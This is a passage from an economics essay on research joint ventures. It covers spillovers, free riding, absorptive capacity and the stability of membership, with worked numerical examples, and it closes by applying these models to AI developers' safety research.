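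This objection is weaker against the joint venture cartel than against the research cartel. When members of a 1992-style venture share all their results, their production costs are equal however they divide the research spending, so an uneven split gives neither an advantage over the other.

Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, let one firm's research leak more than the other's. A firm that leaks little and whose rival leaks a lot prefers independent research to the joint venture cartel, since it already gets much of what full sharing would bring and gives away little. The joint venture cartel forms only when the two leakage rates are similar. When the rates differ moderately, the firms stay independent, and when they differ a lot, they form a research cartel.

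### Ventures without spillovers

In these models, firms choose how much research to do but not which research. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) instead models two firms choosing among a range of possible approaches to one innovation. Only one approach will work, nobody knows which, and some cost more to try than others. Each firm has a limited budget and pays interest on anything it borrows beyond that. A venture pools the two budgets, splits the costs equally and gives both firms the innovation, so it corresponds to a joint venture cartel.

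The outcome depends on how hard the firms compete. Brunner and colleagues call competition soft if a firm loses less when its rival catches up than it gains when both improve together. A venture then raises the chance of innovation even if no research leaks and financing is free. This can happen when firms compete on price with sufficiently different products, but it never happens in their example with identical products and quantity competition.

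The two bakeries from the introduction are an example of the harder case. Each earns 400 cents if neither has the new recipe and 484 if both do. If only one has it, that bakery earns 576 and the other earns 324. A bakery that has the recipe alone therefore loses 92 cents when its rival gets it too, while each gains 84 if they both get it together, so competition is slightly too strong to count as soft.

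Costs here are divided by the chance that the approach is the right one. A bakery that works alone and borrows will try an approach its rival ignores if the cost plus interest is below 176, its gain from being the only one with the recipe. Both bakeries will try any approach that costs less than 160 with interest, because catching up is worth 160. A venture pays for those approaches once instead of twice. It gains 168 from success, 84 for each bakery, so it will try approaches that cost up to 168 if it doesn't need a loan.

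Without interest, the venture stops at 168 and the rivals at 176, so the venture is less likely to find the recipe. Once the interest rate passes 4.8%, the rivals stop below 168. The venture is then more likely to succeed and spends less in total than the rivals did, provided that the pooled budget covers every approach the two firms would have tried between them. Consumers also benefit, because both firms use whatever the venture finds.

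This seems to conflict with Kamien and colleagues, whose joint venture cartel does at least as well as independent firms under quantity competition, even if nothing leaks and no firm is short of money. The models differ in the size of the innovation. When nothing leaks, the joint venture cartel and independent firms have the same weight in the 1992 model, so they cut costs equally. Firms in that model weigh small changes in spending. In Brunner and colleagues' model the innovation is a single step, and a firm that takes a big step alone gains more than twice what each firm gains when they take it together. As the step shrinks, the interest rate at which the venture overtakes the rivals falls towards zero and the two models agree.

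Spillovers still help in this setting, but they need not be high. If the bakeries had no financial constraints, a venture would raise the chance of innovation if a lone innovator's recipe had more than about a 9% chance of leaking. Higher leakage also lowers the interest rate and the budget that a venture needs. Price competition between identical products is again the exception, because no amount of leakage makes the venture more innovative there. Licensing works against ventures, since a lone innovator that can sell its result has more reason to look for it.

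Brunner and colleagues also found that firms will sometimes form a venture that makes innovation less likely, when competition is almost soft and the money saved on duplicate work outweighs the loss. They assume that the two firms are equal, that running the venture costs nothing and that it doesn't lead to collusion on prices. They suggest that the budget could represent researchers' time or laboratory capacity instead of money, and that a firm can expand these only by paying more for outside help. In that case, even a rich company can be constrained, and sharing the work could let two short-staffed research teams try more approaches than they would separately.

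## Free riding and the capacity to learn inside a venture

In the Kamien, Muller and Zang model, the joint venture cartel performs best because its members are assumed to spend what they agreed and share everything they find. Real members can send their second-best researchers, withhold results or charge ordinary engineering to the research budget, and their partners may never find out. The model also assumes that a firm can use a rival's result immediately, even if it does no research of its own. Some ventures look worse without these two assumptions, but a firm that must do research to learn from its partners also has less room to shirk.

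### Effort that partners cannot see

Suppose two firms run a project together and split the proceeds equally. Each unit of effort by either firm adds 12 to the proceeds, and *e* units of effort cost a firm e²/2. Their combined profit is highest when each firm puts in 12 units, because the last unit then costs the 12 it adds. But each firm keeps only half of what its effort adds, so it puts in only 6.

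| | Effort | Proceeds | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do what is best for the pair | 12 each | 288 | 72 each |
| Each does what is best for itself | 6 each | 144 | 54 each |
| One keeps its promise, the other doesn't | 12 and 6 | 216 | 36 and 90 |

With five members and equal shares, each would put in only 2.4 units.

No other way of dividing the proceeds solves this. A firm will put in 12 units only if it keeps all 12 that its last unit earns, and two firms can't both do that. Economists call this the team problem, or moral hazard in teams, and usually trace it to a 1982 article by Bengt Holmström. One remedy is for the firms to agree to hand all the proceeds to an outsider unless the total reaches 288. Each will then put in 12 units as long as it expects the other to. But if they miss the target, both will want to cancel the agreement, and a research project can miss its target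 through bad luck.

Even a government has difficulty checking a firm's research effort directly, and a venture partner with no power to audit would know less. After the United States introduced a tax credit for extra research in 1981, the research spending that firms reported on their tax forms grew much faster than the spending they reported to a *Business Week* survey. Cassiman (1994), in *Research Joint Ventures and Optimal R&D Policy with Asymmetric Information*, cites this as a sign of how hard it is to know what a firm really spends.

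Hidden effort also changes which projects firms take on together. *Moral Hazard and the Internal Organization of Joint Research* models two entrepreneurs who choose between separate projects and a joint one. When effort is hidden, a joint project has to be more valuable, or combine the two teams' skills better, for them to choose it. As a result, they combine their skills less often than would be best for society.

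### Paying for success and for know-how

In the example above, the firms could observe only the total. In research, people can often see which laboratory succeeded, and a contract can depend on that. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991), in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, modelled firms that each learn something privately, may share it, and then separately try to turn it into an innovation. The best-informed firm's knowledge is all that the others need. Nobody can see effort, but everyone can see who succeeds and what each firm discloses. A firm can conceal knowledge but can't claim more than it has.

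In an invented example of payment for success, an innovation is worth 120 if at least one of two firms succeeds, and a firm must spend 120*p*² to succeed with probability *p*. The firms' combined profit is highest when each has a one-in-three chance of success.

| Payment rule | Each firm's chance of success | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Split the 120 evenly, whoever succeeds | 0.20 | 16.8 |
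| A lone winner keeps all 120; they split it if both succeed | 0.40 | 19.2 |
| A lone winner keeps 100 and pays the other 20; they split it if both succeed | 0.33 | 20.0 |

The even split gives firms too little incentive to work. Under winner-takes-all, they work too hard, because when both succeed, each collects 60 that the pair would have had anyway. The third rule corrects for this without involving an outsider.

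Now suppose that only firm A knows how to attempt the innovation. Under the third rule, A's expected profit is 20.8 if it keeps quiet and 20 if it tells B, which raises B's expected profit from 8.3 to 20. Both would gain if B paid A a fee between 0.8 and 11.7 for telling. The fee doesn't depend on who succeeds later, so it leaves effort unchanged. Bhattacharya and his co-authors likewise show that combining payments made before development with payments that depend on success can produce both full disclosure and the right effort. They also found cases in which only the firms that succeed need to pay the best-informed one. This is useful if members have no money until something works, or might leave once they have learned what they wanted.

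d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998), in *Knowledge as a public good*, extended the result to ventures in which every member knows something the others can use. A suitable contract still exists if what one firm knows gives no clue to what the others know. The price is a weaker guarantee to the members. Each expects to profit when it signs, before it has learned anything, but it may regret signing once it finds that it holds the most valuable piece. Firms would therefore have to commit themselves early and stay committed. In both versions, a court must be able to check what each firm disclosed and which firms succeeded.

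Firms may also hide how good they are. A venture earns most if its better laboratories do more of the work, but only each firm knows how good its own people are. *Coordinating Research Through Research Joint Ventures* (Gandal and Scotchmer, 1993) shows that a venture can still reach the investment that maximises joint profit, without outside money and without any firm expecting to lose by joining. It can do this by making payments depend on signs of ability that appear later.

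Suppose a good laboratory solves a certain problem 80% of the time and a weak one 40%. A firm that claims to be good receives 1 from its partner if it succeeds and pays 4 if it fails. On average a good laboratory breaks even and a weak one loses 2, and the partners can scale up both payments until a weak laboratory loses more by lying than it gains. This works only if the partners can see how much each firm invests. If investment is also hidden, a failure could be due to low ability or low investment, and the venture can no longer both balance its budget and keep every firm willing to join.

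### When nobody can check disclosure

Much know-how exists only in people's heads, and it is hard to prove that a firm held something back. *Disclosure of know-how in research joint ventures* (Perez-Castrillo and Sandonis, 1997) examines how members facing this problem decide what to tell their partners. If no court can verify disclosure, pay can depend only on the project's outcome, and each member needs a reason of its own to share.

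Suppose a project succeeds 10% of the time if neither of two partners shares its know-how, 30% if one does and 80% if both do. Success is worth 30 to each. Sharing costs a firm 10, because its partner can use the know-how against it elsewhere. If both share, each expects 14. If neither does, each expects 3. Neither will share first, since a firm that shares alone expects to lose 1. But if one firm can bind itself to share, the other does best by sharing too.

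In *Unilateral commitments to disclose know-how in research joint ventures*, Sandonis (2003) found that such one-sided commitments work only if the partners' technologies complement each other, the innovation is neither too valuable nor too minor, and the partners' absorptive capacity is not very high. The example has the same limits. The second firm won't follow if success is worth less than 20, and both firms share without any commitment if it is worth more than 50. A partner that absorbs know-how very easily would raise the cost of sharing, and the commitment fails if that cost exceeds 15.

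Leakage of know-how can make rivals less willing to cooperate. Rosenkranz's *To Reveal or Not to Reveal* models firms with private know-how that decide whether to cooperate and then compete for a patent. If know-how that one firm reveals on its own spills over to the other, refusing to cooperate is always a possible outcome, and in one version of the patent contest it is the only one when spillovers are high. Joint budgets do the most good when spillovers are high, so firms may trust each other least in the ventures that would benefit society most.

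Ownership can substitute for some of the missing contract terms. *Know-how disclosure and incomplete contracts* considers two parties that invest in their own skills and decide how much to tell each other, and finds that joint ownership with a veto for each side works best. The veto stops either party from exploiting the result alone. Partners can also change how much they learn. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, found that firms in an alliance sometimes race to learn from each other, but in other cases reduce their own absorptive capacity, or open up their operations, to make their partner's learning easier.

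### Ventures whose spillovers the government cannot see

Cassiman moves the information problem from the partners to the regulator. In his model, each of two firms has either a high or a low spillover, which only that firm knows at first. A venture benefits society if at least one firm has a high spillover and harms it if both are low. The firms always profit from a venture, so a low-spillover firm has an incentive to claim that its spillover is high.

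The government asks each firm to report its spillovers separately and commits itself to a rule for approving ventures. It can't check the reports, so it compares them. Suppose both firms have low spillovers with probability 0.4, both have high spillovers with probability 0.4, and they differ with probability 0.2. Suppose also that a venture always earns a low-spillover firm the same extra profit. When bad ventures do enough damage to make screening worthwhile, the best rule approves every pair that reports high, a quarter of the pairs that report low, and no pair whose reports differ. A low-spillover firm then gains nothing by lying, because its rival probably has low spillovers too, and if the rival reports honestly, the reports will differ and the government will reject the venture. The rule still approves some bad ventures and blocks all the good ones between unlike firms.

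Subsidies improve on this. The government can offer a firm that admits to a low spillover as much as it would have earned from the venture, in effect paying rivals not to form one. Cassiman shows that such subsidies are useless only when raising public money is very expensive. In the 1988 example with a spillover of 0.2, a joint budget costs society 182 and earns the two firms about 62 in total, so subsidies would be useless only if each dollar of tax raised cost society more than 2.9 additional dollars. Politics would be a bigger obstacle than the cost of raising the money.

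Cassiman's scheme requires a government that sticks to its rule even when it knows a particular venture is bad, and that resists lobbying. American law does no such screening. Cassiman worried about John Scott's 1988 finding that the cooperation registered under the 1984 act was not in industries where firms had serious trouble with leakage. If so, the act had attracted the ventures that the theory gives the least reason to trust.

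### Why a firm needs research to use research

Everything so far supposes that the partner who receives know-how can use it. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that firms do research partly in order to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Using the symbols from the earlier models, firm 1's effective research is

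X₁ = x₁ + α(x₁) · (βx₂ + T)

T is knowledge from outside the industry, and α is the firm's absorptive capacity, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the firm's own research.

Suppose a firm that does x₁ units of research absorbs a share α = x₁/(x₁ + 10) of outside knowledge, and 5 units of outside knowledge are available. A firm that does no research absorbs none of them, a firm that does 10 units absorbs 2.5, and a firm that does 30 absorbs 3.75. For the firm doing 10 units, each extra unit of research adds 1.125 units of knowledge at the margin, because it also helps the firm absorb more of what others have found.

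Spillovers therefore both discourage and encourage research. A firm still dislikes helping its rival, but when more of the rival's work leaks, the firm has more to learn and so more reason to do the research that lets it learn. Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers can raise an industry's total research on balance. They also predicted that research spending would respond more strongly to outside knowledge when that knowledge is hard to learn, such as basic science not adapted to a firm's needs, because firms need research of their own to absorb it.

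Cohen and Levinthal tested this on American companies' business units, using survey data to explain research spending as a share of sales. The survey variables included how relevant various fields of science were to each industry and how well firms could protect their results. The effects of both on spending depended on the kind of outside knowledge and how easy it was to learn. Spending generally rose more with the relevance of basic sciences than with that of applied ones. Their paper *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) brought the argument and the test to management scholars, who adopted the term.

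The evidence is indirect because the regressions relate spending to industry conditions and don't measure whether firms learn. An industry close to basic science may offer better projects as well as knowledge that is harder to learn, and either would raise spending. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, list later studies that support the idea, including work on industries in thirteen rich countries and a case study of drug companies. They consider a 1998 study by Katharine Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive. It used one set of data to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure spillovers. The innovators' exports responded more to spillovers and less to costs.

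### Research that a partner can use

Firms also choose how useful their research will be to others. Kamien and Zang (2000), in *Meet me halfway*, gave each of two firms a choice of how firm-specific to make its research, measured by *s* from 0 (useful to anyone) to 1 (useful only to itself). Firm 1's effective research becomes

X₁ = x₁ + β(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) · x₁^s₁ · x₂^(1 − s₁)

A firm with wholly general research (s₁ = 0) can learn without doing any research itself, provided its rival's work is not wholly specific. A firm with wholly specific research neither teaches nor learns. A firm whose research is partly specific can learn only if both firms do some research. If everything leaks and both firms do 10 units with *s* at one half, each learns 2.5 units from the other. If firm 1 alone cuts its research to 2.5 units, it learns 1.25, and if it does none, it learns nothing.

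The firms choose their type of research first, then their budgets, then their output. Rivals that set budgets separately choose firm-specific research unless there is no danger of leakage. Partners that set budgets together choose general research of the same type. The venture therefore stops firms from making their work unusable to each other, an effect the earlier models left out.

The case for ventures is stronger if rivals working separately would make their research too specific to help each other. In the 1988 example with a spillover of 0.8, a joint budget raised buyers' gains plus profits from 5,510 to 6,015. But the 5,510 assumes that rivals let 80% of their results leak. If they instead made their research wholly specific, nothing would leak and the total would be only 5,000. The venture would then add 1,015 instead of 505.

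Leahy and Neary reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They treat the difficulty of learning as a fact about the technology, δ, which runs from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible) and which firms can't change. They define an effective spillover, the value to a firm of one more unit of its rival's research compared with one more unit of its own. With two equal firms and a formula that Kamien and Zang had used in an earlier draft, it is

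effective spillover = β(1 − δ)² / [1 + βδ(1 − δ)]

Free riding falls when a rival's research is harder to learn from, because the firm absorbs less of that research and its own research becomes more valuable as a way to learn.

| Difficulty of learning (δ) | Effective spillover if 80% leaks | Effective spillover if everything leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
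| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

A joint budget with no extra sharing increases research only if the effective spillover exceeds 0.5. Once difficulty passes 0.23, the spillover can't reach that level even if every result leaks, so such a budget would always reduce research. Grünfeld, in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, a reply to Kamien and Zang, also found that learning effects raise the spillover a venture needs before it increases research. He added that strong learning effects are not necessarily good for society, and that in a large market society does best when they are small.

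Leahy and Neary show that, for any spillover outside the venture, independent research is better for society than even a venture with full sharing once difficulty is high enough. That threshold can be high, though. With the numbers from the 1988 example, a joint venture cartel remains better until difficulty reaches about 0.79 if a fifth of the research would leak anyway, and about 0.62 if half would. Their objection is therefore much stronger against research cartels than against ventures that share everything.

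The disagreement is about why a rival's research is hard to use. A venture can remove the obstacle if firms create it on purpose, with private formats or methods that suit only their own products, but sharing documents will not make the research easier to use if the work is simply difficult. Both causes probably apply to most research, and neither model provides a way to estimate how much each contributes.

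Leahy and Neary also found that more knowledge from outside the industry further lowers the effective spillover between rivals. Firms then worry less about helping their rivals and do more research. Governments can therefore counter underinvestment by funding public research, without approving any venture.

### Members that keep their own laboratories

The need to learn makes free riding less attractive. *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production* (Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues, 2026) models people who divide their time between producing knowledge and learning from others. Someone who spends a share *q* of their time producing earns *w* per unit of that time. During the rest of their time, they earn an amount proportional to what everyone else has produced.

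If learning takes no preparation, people free ride until copying is no better than producing. Everyone then ends up with *w*, the same as if nobody could share, a puzzle the anthropologist Alan Rogers pointed out in 1988. If a person can use others' knowledge only in proportion to *q*, nobody can rely on copying alone.

If *w* is 1 and the value of others' knowledge is 4 when all the others produce full time, Denrell and colleagues' formulas give the following.

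| | Share of time spent producing | Payoff per person |
|---|---|---|
| Learning takes no preparation, each chooses alone | 25% | 1.00 |
| Learning takes preparation, each chooses alone | 68% | 1.27 |
| Learning takes preparation, everyone does what is best for the group | 77% | 1.32 |
| Learning takes no preparation, everyone does what is best for the group | 63% | 1.56 |

The obstacle to learning raises output and pay, and brings people who choose independently close to the best the group could do with the obstacle in place. They would do better still if learning were effortless and everyone kept a promise to produce, but partners can't enforce that promise. Denrell and colleagues conclude that close control from above may matter for simple knowledge that is easy to write down, but may be unnecessary for complex, tacit knowledge. The people in their model don't compete for customers, though,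 so they have no reason to withhold knowledge.

Firms that share research do more of it when they have to work to understand each other's results, even if they sell against each other. Suppose that two firms in the 1988 example share everything, keep separate budgets and learn as in Leahy and Neary's version. Each does 6.3 units of research if learning is effortless, 11.2 at a difficulty of 0.2 and 15.4 at 0.5. Each would do 12.5 if they shared nothing and no results leaked. An information-sharing venture cuts research in the Kamien, Muller and Zang model, but it need not do so when learning takes effort.

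This protection applies only where members share the results of their own research, because then the work a firm does to learn is also its contribution. If the venture runs a separate laboratory, a member can keep a good team at home to absorb the results and still send the laboratory too little money or its weaker staff.

A separate laboratory also won't fully replace members' own research, because they need that research to use its results. Suppose the results are worth 100 to a member that can use all of them. A member that does *x* units of its own research can use x/(x + 10) of the results, and each unit costs 2.5. It does best with 10 units, which let it use half the results. If the results become worth 400, it does best with 30 units and can use three quarters. A member that closed its own laboratory could use none of them. The same would be true of an AI developer that paid into a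 joint safety fund and dismissed its safety team, at least for findings that take expertise to apply.

*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do joint and separate research in parallel. They first decide how much to spend on each, then compete on quantity. The two kinds of research reinforce each other, and information that partners share in the joint project also helps their separate work. With two firms, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and this proportion rises with spillovers and information sharing. Consumers do best when spillovers and sharing are at intermediate levels, while firms prefer higher spillovers, which go with a lower level of deliberate sharing. The model also supports subsidizing half the cost of joint research, whatever the other conditions.

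Cassiman quotes a 1985 estimate by Fusfeld and Haklisch that members of research ventures carried out a third of cooperative research in their own facilities. Some of this work is the duplication that ventures are supposed to remove, but members need some of it to understand their partners' research. Company accounts don't separate the two. Economists have debated whether members' spending fell after the American chip consortium SEMATECH began. When spending does fall after a venture begins, members may have stopped repeating each other's work, started to free ride, or reduced their ability to use the results.

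## Who joins, who stays out and whether the group holds together

In most of the models so far, every firm in the industry joins the venture, but real ventures are usually smaller. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) cites a 1986 study of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which covered an entire industry. Firms outside a venture also contribute to the industry's total research, and they may do more or less of it when their rivals pool theirs.

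### When a group is stable

A venture's membership is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider who wants to join would be welcome. Atallah also requires that the remaining members would not gain by expelling anyone.

Suppose three bakeries each make loaves for 40 cents apiece, and the price of a loaf in cents is again 100 minus the total number sold. Each bakery sells 15 loaves and earns 225 cents. A chemist will develop a recipe that saves 8 cents a loaf for a fee of 120 cents, but she needs the know-how of at least two bakeries, so none can hire her alone. If two bakeries hire her, they split the fee and both use the recipe. Some share of the saving, called the spillover, also reaches the third bakery for free.

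| Spillover to the third bakery | Profit of each member if two join | Profit of the third bakery outside | Profit of each if all three join | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 301 | 121 | 249 | Members keep the third out |
| 0.5 | 264 | 196 | 249 | Members keep the third out |
| 0.75 | 246 | 240 | 249 | All three join |
| 1 | 229 | 289 | 249 | The third stays out by choice |

When all the venture's findings leak, the third bakery earns 64 more than it did before the venture and pays nothing. Joining would cost it 40. Each bakery would rather stay out while the other two join, so each may wait for the others to sign.

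When none of the venture's research leaks, the third bakery's profit falls from 225 to 121, because its rivals can now undercut it. It would pay its share of the fee to join, but the members would lose by letting it in. Splitting the fee three ways would save each member 20, while giving up their cost advantage over the third bakery would reduce each member's profit by 72. The venture harms the third bakery whenever the spillover is below two thirds, and the members keep it out until the spillover reaches about 0.71.

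If safer products win customers the way cheaper loaves do, and a group of AI developers published all its joint safety research, developers outside the group would be in the bottom row.

### Why members stop too early

A new member brings money and knowledge, but it also becomes a stronger competitor. Existing members weigh these effects and ignore what buyers would gain. With no spillover, the three bakeries sell 45 loaves without the venture, 49 if two join and 51 if all three do. Buyers therefore benefit even when one bakery is left out, though less than when all three join.

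Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, found that the venture firms form is usually smaller than the best one, which includes every firm. She concluded that governments should encourage industry-wide agreements in high-technology industries, but Atallah points out that she measured the benefit to society by firms' profits alone. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, modelled firms that could form several groups to cut their costs, and found that the groups were unequal in size and inefficient.

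An outsider might pay to join. With no spillover, joining is worth 128 to the third bakery and costs the two members 104 in total, so a payment between those amounts would leave all three better off. But if the recipe saved more than about 13 cents a loaf, the members would lose more by admitting the third bakery than it would gain, so no payment it was willing to make could persuade them. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Joint Ventures with Efficiency Gains*, likewise found that payments between firms do not remove the strategic motive for keeping rivals' costs high.

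Governments could pay firms to cooperate instead. *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks* (Hsieh, König and Liu, 2025) models firms that choose both their partners and their research effort. A subsidy aimed at particular collaborations could do more good than a uniform one, and society could gain up to five times what the targeted subsidy costs.

### How sharing inside the group changes its size

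In Atallah's model, the members decide how much to tell each other, and a share *k* of whatever they tell each other leaks to outsiders. Each of M members learns from M − 1 partners, while each of N outsiders picks up a share *k* of the work of all M. Sharing raises the members' profits only if

k < (M − 1)(N + 1) / (M × N)

Members share everything below that limit and nothing above it. A venture of two facing ten outsiders will share as long as no more than 55% leaks. A venture with more members than outsiders will share even if everything leaks. With five members and five outsiders, an outsider learns more than a member does once more than 80% leaks, but the members keep sharing until leakage reaches 96%, because they still gain from their own lower costs.

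Atallah then calculated which venture size is stable in an industry of ten firms, and which gives the highest total of profits and buyers' gains.

| Leakage (k) | Stable size | Best size for society | Do members share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 8 or 9 | Everything |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 7 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 | 10 | Everything |
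| 1 | 2 | 10 | Nothing |

When leakage is 0.7 or less, members turn applicants away, and when it is 1, outsiders don't want to join, as in the bakery example. Members are more willing to admit outsiders as leakage rises, because an outsider that already gets most of the saving becomes only a little stronger by joining. Larger groups can also keep sharing at higher levels of leakage. When little leaks, the best size is below ten because a joint budget then holds back research, and does so more with each new member.

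As leakage rises, each member does less research and each outsider does more, because the outsiders' costs fall, so they sell more and gain more from any further saving. But in Atallah's simulation the industry's total cost savings still shrink, because the members' cutbacks outweigh what outsiders gain. These sizes come from a model of a single industry of identical firms, in which only one venture can form and its members don't also fix their output together.

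Bourreau, Doğan and Manant (2010), in *Size of RJVs and Degree of Cooperation in Product Development*, studied how many components of a product the partners develop together. In their simulations, larger ventures cooperate on fewer components if either the venture's size or the number of shared components is fixed in advance, but on more if firms choose both.

### Open and exclusive membership

Any firm may join a research joint venture with open membership, while one with exclusive membership admits a firm only if the existing members agree. Members of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, for example, voted on whether a firm could buy shares in it.

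Yi found that if a venture lowers its members' costs more as it grows, open membership produces the industry-wide venture that is best for society, while exclusive membership typically doesn't. In the bakery example with no spillover, open membership would let the third bakery in and raise total output from 49 loaves to 51.

The ranking of open and exclusive membership reverses when spillovers are high. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi 1998, later published in a journal as Yi and Shin 2000) models firms that form groups, each of which sets a joint research budget. With high spillovers, exclusive membership leads to more concentrated groups and more total research than open membership. A likely reason is that a firm that wants to leave a large group for a smaller one, and free ride on the large group's research, needs the smaller group's consent. Under either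 rule, firms seldom form the single group of all firms that would be best for society, because they would rather free ride. Forcing a venture to accept all applicants therefore helps most when its results stay inside it.

### When members can cheat

Cooperation can fail even if no member leaves, because a member can stay in the group and stop contributing. Kesteloot and Veugelers (1995), in *Stable R&D Cooperation with Spillovers*, studied partners who deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that cheats may lose the partnership. They found that whether cooperation lasts depends on spillovers and on how hard the partners compete for customers. Large spillovers, as in fundamental research, make cooperation more profitable, but higher profits alone don't determine whether a firm will cheat.

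In the earlier two-firm joint venture cartel, each member earns 1,250 a round, and a member that secretly stops spending earns 1,316. Suppose its partner finds out at the end of the round and ends the venture for good. Both firms then go back to independent research, which earns each 1,166 a round if a fifth of their spending leaks and 1,219 if four fifths do.

| Spillover without the venture | Lowest value of next round's dollar at which cheating doesn't pay | The same, if cheating goes unnoticed for an extra round |
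|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44 cents | 66 cents |
| 0.8 | 68 cents | 82 cents |

A firm might value future profits less than present ones because it is impatient or because the venture may end anyway. When spillovers are high, it must value future profits more to keep to the agreement, since it would still get much of its partner's research after the venture collapsed.

A larger group could expel a member that cheats and continue without it. In the bakery example, the profit of a bakery expelled from the group of three would fall from 249 to 121 if none of the group's results leaked, but rise to 289 if all of them did. Expulsion therefore deters cheating only when the group can keep its results to itself.

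Atallah cites evidence that these ventures often fail. Bruce Kogut found in 1989 that joint ventures are highly unstable, though less so when they are research-intensive. Bureth and colleagues noted in 1997 that precompetitive research produces general knowledge, so members lose less by leaving.

### Large firms and smaller rivals

The models so far have assumed identical firms, so it hasn't mattered which of them joined. *Strategic Choice of Partners* (Röller, Siebert and Tombak, 2000) extends the Kamien, Muller and Zang model to two firms with different starting costs and no spillovers. The lower-cost firm sells more units, so it earns more from each cent saved per unit. When the firms work separately, it therefore does more research and its cost advantage grows. In a venture with full sharing, both firms get the same saving and the cost gap stays the same.

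Suppose that in the earlier two-firm example, one firm's unit cost starts 30 below the other's. Without a joint venture, the gap widens to 45, and the larger, lower-cost firm earns 2,800 while the smaller one earns 175. In a joint venture cartel, they earn 2,756 and 506 before paying for 313 of research. Even if the smaller firm paid for all the research, the larger one would be 44 worse off than without the venture. The smaller firm would gain only 19, too little to make up the larger firm's loss, so the venture doesn't form. In this example, the venture fails to form when the larger firm would start with more than about 72% of sales.

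Buyers are no worse off in the example, because total output is 75 either way. Röller and colleagues accept that, in general, prices could rise or fall. They still think competition authorities should worry about "overexclusive" ventures, whereas the Department of Justice said in 1985 that joint research rarely raises concerns unless a venture includes too many firms.

Researchers tested whether firms choose partners of similar size, using 174 ventures from the U.S. notices of 1988 to 1994. These gave 20,942 possible pairs of firms, of which 502 were in a venture together.

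One equation estimates whether a pair of firms joins a research joint venture. Another estimates how the ratio of research spending to revenue changes, separately for pairs that joined and pairs that didn't. Both equations are needed because firms may join in order to spend less, and joining also changes what they spend. The spending equation predicts how each pair's ratio would have changed had it made the opposite choice, and the predicted difference between joining and staying out goes into the joining equation.

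Firms with similar assets were more likely to join together. A one-unit increase in the measure of the size gap lowers the estimated chance of joining by 11.4 percentage points (standard error 3.3). Only 2.4% of pairs had joined at all, so that slope can't hold over a whole unit, and the estimate is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its strength. Ventures with more members, or with members of similar size, spent more on research per firm, but the equation explains less than 4% of the variation in spending.

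The measure is flawed because it divides the gap in assets by the logarithm of the number of members. If one firm has half the assets of the other, it equals 0.72 in a venture of two and 0.22 in a venture of ten, so some of the apparent effect of firm size could come from the number of members. The test also fits the theory loosely, because only about 19% of the pairs came from the same broad industry, and a firm has no market share to protect from a partner that sells something else. Firms may also prefer partners of their own size because they can learn from each other more easily.

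Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues (2002), in *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures*, reach a different prediction, that a venture is more valuable to rivals than to firms that gain from each other's sales. A miller gains if the local bakery sells more bread, so the two would share discoveries without a venture, but rival bakeries wouldn't.

In one model, inequality between partners makes a discovery more valuable to a firm that keeps it secret, which reduces the gain from sharing. But unequal partners also earn more in total if neither discovers anything, so they risk less by closing one laboratory and relying on the other. Partners that want to avoid duplicate work may therefore gain from being unequal.

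They tested this on Eureka, a European programme that gives a quality label to research projects proposed by firms. They compared 148 pairs of firms that shared a project in 1995–96 with 500 pairs drawn at random from the same firms. In 35% of the real pairs, both firms were in the same narrow industry, compared with 5% of the random pairs. That fits their theory, although firms that wanted to collude would also choose partners in their own industry.

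The evidence that relative size matters is weaker. The chance of joining peaks when the smaller firm has about 40% of the larger one's sales, but the effect disappears when size is measured by employees. The average sales ratio is also almost the same in real and random pairs, at about 0.25.

Even the real partners were therefore very unequal on average, and Barba Navaretti and colleagues conclude that ventures seem to link large firms with small ones, whereas Röller and colleagues conclude that large firms tend to exclude smaller rivals. Differences in the countries, the kinds of research and the measures of size could all explain the disagreement. Both studies drew their pairs from firms that had joined at least one venture, so neither can show what kept other firms out.

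## The models restated for safety research

In the models so far, research lowers the cost of making a product. Safety research lowers the chance that a product does harm, which changes what a developer gains from the research and what its rivals lose. Safety may win customers, as a lower price does. An accident at one developer may hurt all of them. Some safety work also makes AI models more capable, which helps sales but can add to the danger.

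How much each effect matters depends on who would get hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews economic models of accidents and treats injuries to customers separately from injuries to outsiders. Customers will pay for their own safety if they can judge it, and when products are close substitutes, firms may compete so hard on safety that they overspend on it. Outsiders pay the firm nothing, so firms protect them mainly because of the law. A bank will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger attack a power grid.

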